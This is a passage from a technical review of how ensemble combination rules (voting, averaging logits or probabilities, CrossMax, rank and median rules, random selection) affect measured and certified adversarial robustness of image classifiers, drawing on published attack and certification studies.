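| 5 | 40.75% | 36.01% | 40.87% |
| 8 | 39.35% | 34.03% | 39.43% |

Majority voting again did worst, by 4 to 5 points, but softmax averaging and logit summation were practically tied. This is probably because adversarial training tends to produce less confident networks, and the two rules nearly agree when margins are small. The paper doesn't report the margins, so this explanation is a guess. It is consistent with the earlier experiment by Grefenstette and colleagues, whose four adversarially trained networks kept 49.7% accuracy with averaged probabilities and 48.7% with averaged logits.

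Adding more sub-models made these adversarially trained ensembles less robust under every rule, although clean accuracy rose from about 84% to 87%. Without adversarial training, larger ensembles had been more robust. Whether adding sub-models helps therefore depends on how they were trained, whichever rule is used to combine them.

### A weaker attack gives a different ranking

Each of these figures is only an upper bound on robustness, so the ranking of the rules can be wrong if an attack works well against one rule and badly against another.

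The best rule depended on the attack in tests of the adversarially trained Dverge ensemble with three sub-models. Under PGD, majority voting kept 55.35% accuracy, more than 10 points above either of the other rules. Under MORA, it kept 38.24%, the lowest of the three. A researcher who tested only with PGD would therefore have recommended the rule that was least robust to MORA.

The twelve ensembles without adversarial training show the same problem. The table shows how often each rule ranked first under each attack, and the average drop in robust accuracy from PGD to the longer version of MORA. The counts and averages come from Yu and colleagues' reported figures.

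| Rule | First under PGD | First under MORA | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax averaging | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10.4 points |
| Majority vote | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10.2 points |
| Logit summation | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4.7 points |

The PGD results alone would not have shown which rule was most robust, because each rule did best in some of the comparisons. Logit summation had a clear lead under MORA, mainly because its measured robustness fell less from PGD to MORA than that of the other rules.

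An even better attack seems unlikely to reverse the order again for Dverge. With the logits of five sub-models summed, accuracy was between 49.6% and 49.8% under AutoAttack, two other attack collections and MORA. With voting, it ranged from 34.5% to 40.9%. The agreement on the sum suggests that the attacks found nearly all the adversarial examples, although they might all have missed the same ones. For logit summation to fall below the vote, a new attack would have to fool the sum on another 15% of the test images without lowering the vote's accuracy further.

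Results vary more between attacks for GAL. With eight sub-models and summed logits, accuracy was 40.9% under one of the attack collections and 30.7% under MORA. GAL's measured robustness under each of the three rules may therefore be off by several percentage points.

For the mixed trio of 2020, the sum's measured robustness is only 51.9%. The vote could be less robust than the sum only if a better attack lowered the vote's figure by more than 5.4 points and lowered the sum's by less. On the adversarially trained Dverge votes, MORA lowered the AutoAttack figure by 1.3 to 1.7 points. A similar drop would leave the mixed trio's vote at around 55.6%, still clearly above the sum. But Yu and colleagues did not test that trio, and their AutoAttack runs did not target the weakest sub-model, so the size of any further drop is uncertain.

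AutoAttack is not always stronger than PGD when a system has several outputs. *NEO-KD* (2023) studies multi-exit networks, which have classifiers at several depths. On CIFAR-100, its defended network averaged 39.4% accuracy across seven exits under AutoAttack but only 22.8% under 100-step PGD, although the paper notes that AutoAttack is usually stronger on single-exit networks. An attack that is strong against single models therefore may not give a tight bound on an ensemble's robustness.

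### Why did the two studies disagree?

The studies used different attack limits and kinds of training, but neither difference explains the disagreement. The vote still came last with adversarially trained Dverge sub-models at ε = 0.03, which match the 2020 study in both respects. The 2020 study offers a better clue, because its three TRADES models gave the order that Yu and colleagues later found, with logit summation ahead of the vote, while its mixed trio gave the reverse.

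This suggests that logit summation may be more robust when the sub-models have logits of similar scale and are about equally hard to fool, and that voting may be more robust when one sub-model is weak and overconfident.

The first half fits the model of attack effort, in which defeating logit summation takes at least as much effort as defeating a vote if all margins fall equally fast. Logit summation uses the size of each margin, which a vote discards. When the sub-models are alike, a large margin is a reasonable sign that a sub-model's prediction will be hard to change.

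The second half fits the mixed trio's results. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) also warns that one strongly fooled network can dominate an average of logits.

Both data sets are consistent with the hypothesis, but neither was designed to test it. Yu and colleagues don't report how large each sub-model's logits were or how robust each was alone, so we can only infer from the shared architecture and training method that the sub-models were alike. Devvrit and colleagues don't report logit sizes either. They show that the PGD-trained model drove the sum to the wrong class, but they don't show whether this happened because its logits were unusually large or because its margin fell especially fast under attack.

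One of their results also seems to contradict the hypothesis that logit summation is better for similar sub-models. They formed ensembles of three from five defences whose robust accuracies were within a percentage point of one another. The best ensemble using majority voting had a robust accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 57.9% for the best using logit summation.

This result doesn't deserve much weight. Both figures are maxima over several trios, so the best sum and the best vote may come from different sub-models. The attacks also differed, and if a stronger attack lowered the vote by the 1.3 to 1.7 points seen with Dverge, the two rules would be about level. Models can also be equally robust even if their logits differ in scale, because multiplying a model's logits by ten changes neither its answers nor its true robustness. However, the search covered about 20 sums and only ten votes, which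 gave logit summation more chances to reach a high maximum. So the result is still at least mild evidence that similar robustness alone isn't enough for logit summation to win.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

The hypothesis combines two properties, weakness and overconfidence. An experiment could separate them by rescaling one sub-model's logits. This leaves every vote the same, so only the results of logit summation and softmax averaging can change.

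A researcher could start with the mixed trio of 2020, dividing the PGD-trained model's logits by a constant until its typical margin on clean images matched those of the other two, and then attacking the summed logits again. If overconfidence was the main cause, robust accuracy should rise well above 51.9%. If it stayed near 52%, the more likely cause would be that the PGD-trained model is easy to fool even with its logits rescaled.

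The reverse test would be to multiply one model's logits by ten in an ensemble of three TRADES models. That model would then nearly determine the sum, and robust accuracy should fall only slightly, from 56.4% towards the 54.1% of a single TRADES model, because the dominant model is no weaker than the others. Doing the same to the PGD-trained model in the mixed trio should push robust accuracy towards 46.9%, so an overconfident member does most of its damage when it is also weak.

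Devvrit and colleagues already trained models that could be used to separate the effect of a weak member from that of a different training method. Besides their standard TRADES models, they trained versions with less emphasis on robustness. The weakest kept 50.1% accuracy under FAB, compared with 54.0% for the standard version. A majority vote of this model and two standard ones kept 57.6% under the five basic attacks, slightly more than the 57.1% for three standard models. They didn't report logit summation for this trio. If summation also held up, a weak member alone would not be enough to make it fail.

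Adding softmax averaging to the comparison would also help, because it limits how much any one sub-model can contribute. If the PGD-trained model's logits are very large, softmax averaging should be much more robust than logit summation. If the logits are of ordinary size, the two rules should give similar results, as they did for the adversarially trained Dverge ensembles.

A fair test would also need to treat ties the same way and use the same attacks for every rule. The researcher should attack the summed logits, attack the weakest sub-model and attack with MORA's weights, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. The choice of attack matters even for majority voting. Rescaling doesn't change which images fool a vote, but it can change what an attack finds, because the weakest-first method picks its target by probability. The researcher should also train each kind of sub-model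 several times. Yu and colleagues repeated their attacks five times, with standard deviations of at most 0.05 points, but repeating an attack on the same weights doesn't show how much the ranking varies between trained ensembles.

### Votes on altered copies of a text

Comparisons in other fields can mislead for the same reason that a weak attack on images can. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared averaged logits with a majority vote in defences for text classifiers. These defences run one classifier, here the language model BERT, on many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers, so the ensemble is one model with many inputs, not separate sub-models.

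The test used 1,000 news articles, with 100 altered copies of each. The attack, TextFooler, finds words that influence the classifier's prediction and replaces them with synonyms that lower the score of the correct class. It could change at most 30% of the words. Without a defence, BERT's accuracy under attack was 19.1%.

| Defence | Alteration | Averaged logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
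| SAFER | Swaps words for synonyms | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK-5% | Hides 5% of the words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK-90% | Hides 90% of the words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy was the same under both rules. Li and colleagues doubted that the vote was as far superior as it looks on these numbers alone. TextFooler relies on the system's scores, and if no synonym lowers the score, it moves to another word. When nearly all copies vote for the same class, replacing one word often changes no votes, so the score doesn't reflect any progress the attack has made.

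The table supports their doubt. Hiding only 5% of the words makes the copies almost identical, and with averaged logits this defence hardly improved on undefended BERT. Switching to voting appeared to add 47 points. With 90% of the words hidden, the copies differ much more, so vote shares are more likely to change gradually, and the advantage of voting shrank to 10 points. If voting made the classifier itself more robust, there would be no obvious reason for the gain to be largest where the copies are most alike.

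Li and colleagues still expected voting to help in practice, since an attacker who can't use the scores needs a harder attack. But they recommended averaged logits for showing that a defence works. Their experiment measured how much voting obstructs one score-based attack, and an attacker with access to the classifier's weights could avoid that obstacle.

### Comparisons since 2023

A brief search of papers from 2023 to 2026 found no replication of either image study, and no paper that attacked the same separate sub-models under all three rules with full access to their weights. The rankings above therefore rest on experiments from 2020 and 2022.

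*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) is the closest later comparison. They trained three, five or seven models on separate parts of the data, often with different architectures and optimisers, and attacked them with adversarial examples made on other models. Averaging probabilities gave the best results. Voting lowered mean robustness by about 2% with three models and 1% with seven. This agrees with the 2022 study, where softmax averaging beat voting in eleven of the twelve ensembles without adversarial training and in all three with it. But Andreina and colleagues didn't test logit summation, and their attacker didn't have the sub-models' weights, so couldn't search directly for the weakest one.

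Other recent work combines outputs without comparing the rules under attack. *NEO-KD* merges the predictions of a multi-exit network's earlier and later exits, and also varies how many exits' outputs are averaged to produce training targets. Averaging neighbouring exits gave 44.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while averaging all of them gave 40.1%, which the paper attributes to the exits becoming too dependent on one another. That experiment changes how the exits learn, so it doesn't show which rule is best for a fixed set of exits. The theory of Deng and Mu covers averaging probabilities and taking the highest one, but not voting or summing logits.

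*StableTTA* (2026) compares all three rules on ordinary images. In one example, the same three sets of logits give a different answer under each rule. The paper links disagreement between logit averaging and voting to the variance of the logits, and finds logit averaging generally more effective when all the outputs come from a single model. The comparison involves no attacker, so it doesn't show whether logit averaging would hold up if someone deliberately made one of those outputs extreme.

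## Do medians, ranks, weights or random choice resist better?

In the mixed trio of 2020, logit summation did badly because one easily fooled model could outweigh two better ones. Several defences use combination rules that limit the influence of any one sub-model. Some take a median or another middle value instead of the mean. Others combine rankings of the classes, give more weight to sub-models that have done well in tests, or pick one sub-model at random for each input.

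Many of these rules, like majority voting, have flat regions or misleading gradients. High accuracy under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has also attacked a smoother surrogate.

### CrossMax on a small table of logits

CrossMax, the rule that *Ensemble everything everywhere* introduced in 2024, borrows an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Its inventors, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, wanted to stop an attacker from winning by making one sub-model extremely confident. The rule has three steps:

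1. Subtract each sub-model's largest logit from all its logits. Its top class then scores 0, and its other classes score below 0.
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the sub-models from all the scores for that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest score across the sub-models. The class with the highest result wins.

Step 3 takes the median for ensembles of equally good models. The table shows an example with three sub-models. Class A is correct, and an attacker has pushed sub-model 3 hard towards B. Each cell lists the scores for A, B and C.

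| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-model 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Sub-model 2 | 4, 3, −2 | 0, −1, −6 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Sub-model 3 | 2, 12, 1 | −10, 0, −11 | −10, 0, −7 |

The medians are 0 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so CrossMax picks A. Logit summation would pick B, by 18 to 11. Softmax averaging would narrowly pick A, with a mean probability of 0.53 against 0.46.

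A majority vote would also pick A. If at least k sub-models rank A first, each of them gives A a 0 in step 1. Step 2 leaves those zeros unchanged, and step 3 returns 0 for A, the highest possible score. With the median, CrossMax therefore agrees with the majority vote whenever more than half the sub-models have the same top class, leaving aside exact ties.

A smaller k weakens this protection, and the released code uses k = 3. By the formula, a class that any three sub-models rank first scores 0, so an attacker who makes three of them rank B first can tie B with A, however many still favour A.

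### Where the gradient of CrossMax leads

While at least k sub-models rank A first, A's final score stays at 0 and has no gradient. B's score still has a gradient, but it can point the wrong way. Suppose that before the attack, sub-model 3 also favoured A, and its score for B after step 1 was −3. The three scores for B are then −2, −1 and −3. Step 2 subtracts −1 from each, giving −1, 0 and −2, with a median of −1.

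That median is sub-model 1's score for B minus sub-model 2's score for B. An attack that follows its gradient to raise it pushes sub-model 1 towards B, ignores sub-model 3, and pushes sub-model 2 away from B, even though sub-model 2 is the closest to switching. The attacker needs two of the three to switch, so this gradient is a poor direction to follow. A plain mean of the logits gives a better direction because it pushes all three towards B.

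Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ordinary networks, none of them robust alone, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. In what seems to be the same set-up at ε = 4/255, the median kept 4% accuracy with step 1 alone and 22% with steps 1 and 2. Both versions choose any class that at least six of the ten networks rank first, so an image that makes six networks choose the same wrong class defeats both. The extra 18 points must come from images on which no class has six votes, or from an attack that works worse against the second version. Testing each version on the examples made against the other would help distinguish these explanations.

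They did check for gradient masking in another way, by replacing the second-highest score in step 3 with a plain mean on a CIFAR-100 ensemble with light adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. These figures are noisy, though. With a plain mean, step 1 subtracts the same constant from every class, so it cannot affect the answer or the gradient, yet accuracy in the same test was 40.6% without step 1 and 48.4% with it.

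### What the re-evaluation found

The full defence first turns each image into a stack of copies at four resolutions, with random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. A single network processes the stack, and small classifiers attached to many of its layers each make a prediction. CrossMax then combines these classifiers, which are the sub-models. The idea came from an experiment in which attacks on the final layer hardly affected the predictions of earlier layers.

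Combining three such networks without adversarial training gave about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained models at the time reached about 74% and 43%. These tests used only 128 CIFAR-10 images and 512 CIFAR-100 images.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it again. They first tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then counting how often the attack found one. It did so only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

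Their own attack replaces CrossMax with a plain mean of the logits, makes adversarial examples against that version, and tests them on the real defence. It then averages the gradient over several random versions of the input (expectation over transformation). Next it runs a few more PGD steps on the real defence, starting from the transferred examples because CrossMax's gradients are more useful close to a successful example. It then restarts this last stage several times. The table gives the accuracy on 100 images after each stage. The last row comes from the corrected 2025 version and the others from the first version.

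| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made against a plain mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random inputs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Full attack, corrected | about 11% | about 14% |

Making the adversarial examples against the plain mean instead of CrossMax lowered the defence's accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. These drops are the best estimate of how much CrossMax itself inflated the measured robustness. If CrossMax had made the defence robust, examples made against a different rule should have failed against it.

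The random inputs also hid some weakness, since averaging the gradient over them lowered accuracy by another 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy 8 and 13 points further than AutoAttack did, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is mainly because so many steps also average out randomness. If so, the random inputs hid about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. This split is rough because the size of each drop depends on the order of the stages, and the final stages deal with randomness and CrossMax together.

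### A correction to the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation reported much lower final figures, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, but Fort found a mistake in its code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* explains that each round of the attack stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but every new round started from the previous round's output. The total change therefore grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, another of the attack's designers, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

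A single round stayed within the limit, so the figures for PGD and for transfer from a plain mean should still be sound. The first version's figures for the extra PGD steps are less certain. Before the restarts, the first version reported 12.5% on CIFAR-100, lower than the corrected result after them, but with 100 images the difference could be chance.

Fort also ran an attack within the limit on a version of the defence that used all 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That network was stronger than the one in the re-evaluation, so the two results are consistent. Both accuracies are well below the 48% first claimed.

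He also argues that some successful attacks on the defence change what an image appears to show. At a lecture, he showed the audience two small attacked images and a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two images and a short list of classes are weak evidence of how often this happens. If it happened often, though, a robust accuracy of 100% would be the wrong goal at this ε.

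### Ranks in place of scores

A sub-model's ranking of the classes contains more information than its vote but leaves out its confidence. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) combines rankings by Borda count, a voting method. With 1,000 classes, each ranking gives 999 points to its first class, 998 to its second and 0 to its last, and the class with the highest total wins. The defence builds simple classifiers from the top five layers of a trained network, without retraining it. Each layer provides two rankings, one based on its positive responses and one on its negative responses.

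Borda count limits a sub-model's influence, but the limit is loose when there are many classes. Suppose nine of ten sub-models rank A first and B second, so B trails by nine points. If the tenth ranks B first and A eleventh, B gains ten points on A and wins. Under a plain vote, A would win nine to one. So an attacker who can push the correct class far down one sub-model's ranking can outweigh nine sub-models that narrowly prefer it, as with logit summation.

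Tiwari and colleagues tested REGroup on ImageNet, using altered images that had already fooled the original network. REGroup correctly classified 48% of those made with PGD, which changed each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, and 40% of those made with the C&W attack. Its accuracy was 21% to 23% on images altered, with no limit on the change, so that the original network was at least 90% confident in a wrong class. On clean images, REGroup's accuracy was 66%, compared with 76% for the original network.

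The attacks targeted the original network's softmax output, not the rankings, so the results measure how well the attacks transfer to REGroup. Tiwari and colleagues cite accuracies of 36% to 71% under three gradient-free attacks as evidence that REGroup doesn't mask its gradients. But those attacks also had to fool the original network, so they didn't directly test the Borda count.

A ranking, like a vote, has almost no useful gradient, but the scores behind it change smoothly. An attacker with full access could add up the layers' scores, lower the correct class's total, and check the result against the real Borda count. CrossMax, which also combines the layers of one network, was not robust once Zhang and colleagues attacked all the layers through a mean. That is a reason to expect REGroup to lose accuracy under such an attack.

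### Giving each sub-model a different question

Error-correcting output codes, or ECOC, change what the sub-models predict. Each class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each sub-model predicts one digit. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted digits. Here is a code for four classes and six sub-models:

```
A = 000000    B = 111100    C = 110011    D = 001111
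```

Any two codewords differ in four places, so if one sub-model is wrong, the string is still closest to the correct codeword. To turn A into B, the attacker has to flip at least three of the first four digits, or two for a tie. In a vote of six ordinary sub-models, turning A into B would take four flips, or three for a tie. If every sub-model is equally hard to flip, the code is therefore easier to defeat than the vote.

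Ordinary sub-models all learn the same task, and adversarial examples transfer between them. In an ECOC ensemble, the sub-models learn different tasks. The first separates classes A and D from B and C, while the third separates A and C from B and D. A change that fools one may therefore have less effect on the other. This advantage depends on how the designer builds the sub-models.

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) found that ECOC ensembles withstood adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the specific defence, better than regular ensembles of convolutional networks. Earlier ECOC defences had only limited robustness, which they improved by changing the architecture, making the sub-models more diverse, and using adversarial training designed for these codes. The improvement therefore comes from the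 training and design as well as the codes, and doesn't show that changing only the rule for combining finished sub-models could help much.

### The geometric median and CEAR

A median can also replace the mean in softmax averaging. The probabilities from one sub-model form a point in a space with one dimension per class. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sub-models' points:

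```
q = the probability list that minimises  |q − p_1| + ... + |q − p_M|
```

With two classes, the points lie on a line and q is the ordinary median. If three sub-models assign probabilities of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.002 to the correct class, the mean is about 0.41 and the median is 0.62, so only the median gives the correct class. With an odd number of sub-models, the two-class median always agrees with a majority vote. With more classes, a sub-model that already disagrees can't move q by going further in the same direction, so an attacker gains little from extreme confidence.

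*CEAR*, a defence published by Sadig, Maleki and colleagues in June 2026, offers this rule and a weighted average. They train five networks, each with a different amount of random noise on its images, and also train each network to imitate the softened probabilities of a teacher network. At test time the defence adds fresh noise to the input. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues state that they want to obfuscate the gradients and logits, though they acknowledge that earlier defences of that kind gave a false sense of security.

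Their other rule, the weighted average, multiplies each network's probabilities by a weight proportional to its certified accuracy, the share of validation images for which a proof guarantees the correct answer. These weights may not differ much. If five networks had certified accuracies of 40%, 42%, 45%, 48% and 50%, their weights would run from 0.18 to 0.22, and the rule would be close to ordinary softmax averaging. Certified accuracy is also measured over a whole set of images, so the weights stay the same when a particular image is attacked.

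Sadig and colleagues attacked one network at a time with three of AutoAttack's methods and measured how often the resulting examples succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the success rate was 46.0% with the weighted average. It was 48.3% with the geometric median, in a version whose networks were all trained with the same amount of noise. The rate was 60.1% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 96.6% for a single network.

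The comparison with the single network favors the ensembles, because the attack used that network's own gradients, while the ensembles faced examples aimed at one member. The paper's three main experiments include no attack on the combined ensemble or on a smooth surrogate for it, and none that averages gradients over the ensemble's noise. Such attacks would not be difficult, since an attacker could use the mean of the five networks' probabilities as a surrogate for the median and average the gradients over several draws of noise. The paper argues that noise on the input is much harder to undo than noise on the logits, which repeated queries can average out. But the CrossMax defence also added noise to the input, and averaging gradients helped the attack on it.

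It is also unclear which rule the median experiments used. The paper defines the geometric median of the probabilities, but when it discusses how much computation the method needs, it describes an average of log-probabilities. That would be equivalent to logit summation, which lets one extreme sub-model dominate.

CEAR's certificates don't depend on hiding gradients, so they are better evidence of its robustness than its attack tests are. On CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and a smoothing noise of 0.25, CEAR with the geometric median and equal training noise certified 51% of images, against 46% for the earlier ensemble and 37% for a single network. At a distance of 1.0 with more noise, the weighted average with varied training noise did best, certifying 20% of images, against 16% for the earlier ensemble and 11% for a single network. These guarantees apply to the ensemble under randomized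 smoothing, not to a single run of the ensemble.

*CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security software, searches for the most robust weights using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones. It combines these weights with adversarial training. *CARE* claims that the result resists several attacks at once, including adaptive ones, and reports that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. Since training and weights changed together, the claim doesn't establish how much the weights contributed.

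### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy, so a developer may want to combine a robust model with a more accurate but fragile one. Bai and colleagues do this in adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS. They favour mixing probabilities rather than logits, for a reason that follows from a short calculation.

Let α be the robust model's weight and 1 − α the accurate model's. Let r be the robust model's probability for the correct class minus its probability for some wrong class, and let a be the same gap for the accurate model. The mixture's gap is

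```
(1 − α) × a + α × r
```

An attacker can push a no lower than −1, so the correct class still wins if r is greater than (1 − α)/α for every wrong class. The gap r must exceed 0.67 when α = 0.6, and 0.25 when α = 0.8. If the robust model keeps such a gap under every allowed change, no attack on the accurate model can alter the answer. This guarantee is impossible when α is 0.5 or less.

Mixing logits gives no such protection, because the accurate model's margin has no lower limit. With α = 0.6 and two classes, a robust model that keeps a margin of 2 under attack has a probability gap of 0.76, so the mixture of probabilities stays correct. The mixture of logits fails once the attacker pushes the accurate model's margin below −3, which is often easy if that model is fragile.

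On clean images, the accurate model should correct the robust one's mistakes. If the accurate model favours the correct class by a margin of 6 and the robust model is slightly wrong, with a margin of −0.5, the mixture's gap is about 0.25 and its answer is right. If the robust model's margin is −2, the gap is −0.06 and the mixture is wrong, whereas mixing logits would give the right answer. Mixing probabilities therefore works best if the robust model has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong, including under attack. The four networks that Grefenstette and colleagues trained together may have had this property, but we can't assume that every robust model does.

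Multiplying the robust model's logits makes it more confident, which increases r on the images it gets right and extends the guarantee to more of them. It also makes the model's errors harder to correct. Choosing α involves a similar compromise.

### Picking one sub-model at random

A randomised ensemble runs one randomly chosen sub-model per query. This takes no more computation than running a single model, and an attacker doesn't know which sub-model will answer. The chance of a correct answer equals the share of sub-models, by weight, that classify the image correctly.

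If an ensemble picks one of three sub-models at random with equal probability, an image that fools only one of them succeeds a third of the time, while a majority vote would always resist it. An image that makes two of them predict the same wrong class always defeats the vote, but succeeds against random choice two thirds of the time. Random choice therefore protects better than voting only against attacks that would defeat the vote.

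Random choice also protects less when the attacker can try repeatedly. If each query draws a new sub-model, an image that fools only one of the three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Using the same randomly chosen sub-model whenever an identical image is submitted would prevent this, but the attacker could then submit slightly different images.

An attack designed for randomised ensembles has existed since 2022, and a small example shows why testers need one. Suppose two sub-models favour the correct class by margins of 3 and 0.5. Changing the image in one direction, up to the allowed limit, lowers the first margin to 1.2 and raises the second to 1.1. Changing it in the opposite direction raises the first to 4.8 and lowers the second to −0.1. An attack on the average margin uses the first direction, because the average falls from 1.75 to 1.15, but both sub-models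 still classify the image correctly. An attack on the second sub-model alone makes it misclassify the image, so half of all queries return the wrong class. A tester who used only the attack on the average would report 100% robust accuracy on this image, when the true expected accuracy is at most 50%.

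## What can be proved about each rule?

Attacks can only give an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Most programs that produce such proofs were built for single networks. The combination rule determines whether proofs about the sub-models together give a proof about the ensemble.

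### Three certified radii and one vote

Suppose a verifier gives each sub-model a certified radius for an image, meaning that no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the sub-model's answer. Three sub-models all answer A, with radii of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. A change smaller than 0.5 can alter only the third sub-model's answer, so A keeps at least two votes and the majority vote has a certified radius of 0.5.

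The same proof works for majority voting with any number of sub-models. If more than half of them provably predict class A everywhere within a distance r of the input, then A wins the vote everywhere within r. With an odd number of sub-models, the vote's certified radius is the median of the individual radii, counting zero for any sub-model that doesn't predict A.

The vote may be more robust than this guarantee. It fails only where two sub-models fail on the same changed image, and changes that alter the second sub-model's prediction may not alter the third's. On this image, though, the best sub-model alone has a certificate of 0.8, so voting has weakened the guarantee. Any gain has to come from different sub-models doing well on different images.

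*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 100 images and three sub-models, each of which certifies 50. A majority vote can certify at most 75 images, because there are 150 certificates and each image needs two. It reaches 75 when exactly two sub-models certify each of those images. If all three sub-models certify the same 50 images, the vote certifies 50. In the worst case, it certifies 25, because all three sub-models certify the same 25 images and only one certifies each of the others.

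They also prove a more general condition. The vote's answer A is certain to survive if, for every other class B,

```
certified votes for A  >  uncertified votes + certified votes for B
```

Certified votes can't change, so B can receive at most its own certified votes plus all the uncertified ones. The condition doesn't require a majority. With seven sub-models, three certified votes for A, one each for B, C and D, and one uncertified vote are enough, since no rival can get more than two. The sub-models may use different verifiers, because the proof depends only on their answers and certificates.

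### Why cascades lose the guarantee

A cascade is another way to combine certified sub-models. It runs them in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no sub-model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last one's answer without a certificate. Wong and colleagues used cascades in 2018 and reported higher certified accuracy than with their best single networks. Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every sub-model's certificate is true.

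For example, suppose a one-dimensional input can change by at most 0.1. Both sub-models output "cat" to the left of a threshold and "dog" to the right. The threshold is −0.07 for sub-model 1 and 0.12 for sub-model 2.

- At the point 0, sub-model 1 is only 0.07 from its boundary, so it can't certify its answer. Sub-model 2 is 0.12 from its boundary, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate.
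- At the point 0.05, sub-model 1 is 0.12 from its boundary and certifies "dog". The cascade returns "dog".

The two points are 0.05 apart, well within the limit, but the answer changes. The certificate correctly guarantees that sub-model 2's answer stays the same near 0, but not that sub-model 2 will still be the one that answers. A vote of the same two sub-models would get no certificate at 0, because one certified vote does not exceed one uncertified vote.

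CasA, the attack that Mangal and colleagues built on this idea, looks for a sub-model that disagrees with the cascade's answer. It then searches for a nearby image on which that sub-model can certify its answer and none of the earlier ones can. If the target is the last sub-model, it only has to give a different answer, without certifying it. Running the verifier at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the gap between the top logits to approximate the distance to the decision boundary. The table shows some results on the 2018 cascades, with each pixel changed by at most ε.

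| Images | ε | Best sub-model, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small networks | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, large networks | 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, large networks | 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small networks | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

Every claimed certified accuracy is too high, because a valid one can't exceed the accuracy under any attack. The attack reduces accuracy very sharply on MNIST. The paper also states that the cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the best sub-model's certified accuracy, but its results show this in only seven of 15 cases. On CIFAR-10, the cascades stayed above that figure in every case, although a stronger attack might bring them below it.

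Voting kept its certificates valid but didn't raise certified accuracy. When Mangal and colleagues applied an equal vote to the cascade's sub-models, certified accuracy on the first MNIST set fell from 95.54% to 0.01%, because each network had been trained only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, so their certificates hardly overlapped. Learning the voting weights instead gave one sub-model a weight of 0.996, so it effectively decided the result alone.

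Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks independently on all the data. The equal vote was now worse than the best sub-model in all eight comparisons, but it came close in most of them, such as 43.48% against 46.43% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The networks differed only in their random starting points and training order, and Mangal and colleagues concluded that they were too similar. Nobody in these experiments trained sub-models to certify overlapping but different sets of images, as the favourable example requires.

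### What an average needs instead

Certificates for the sub-models' answers are not enough to certify softmax averaging or logit summation, because both rules also depend on the sub-models' confidence, which those certificates don't cover. Suppose a verifier proves that two of three sub-models keep answering A within the limit. Some allowed change might still reduce both of their margins to 0.1 and push the third sub-model's margin to −3. Majority voting still answers A, but the mean probability of A is about 0.37 and the summed margin is −2.8, so softmax averaging and logit summation both answer B.

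A verifier that bounds margins can prove more. If it proves that three two-class margins never fall below 2, −0.3 and −0.4, their sum never falls below 1.3, so logit summation is safe. The tanh formula for softmax averaging's contributions shows that it is safe too. These bounds don't certify the majority vote, because two sub-models might switch to B.

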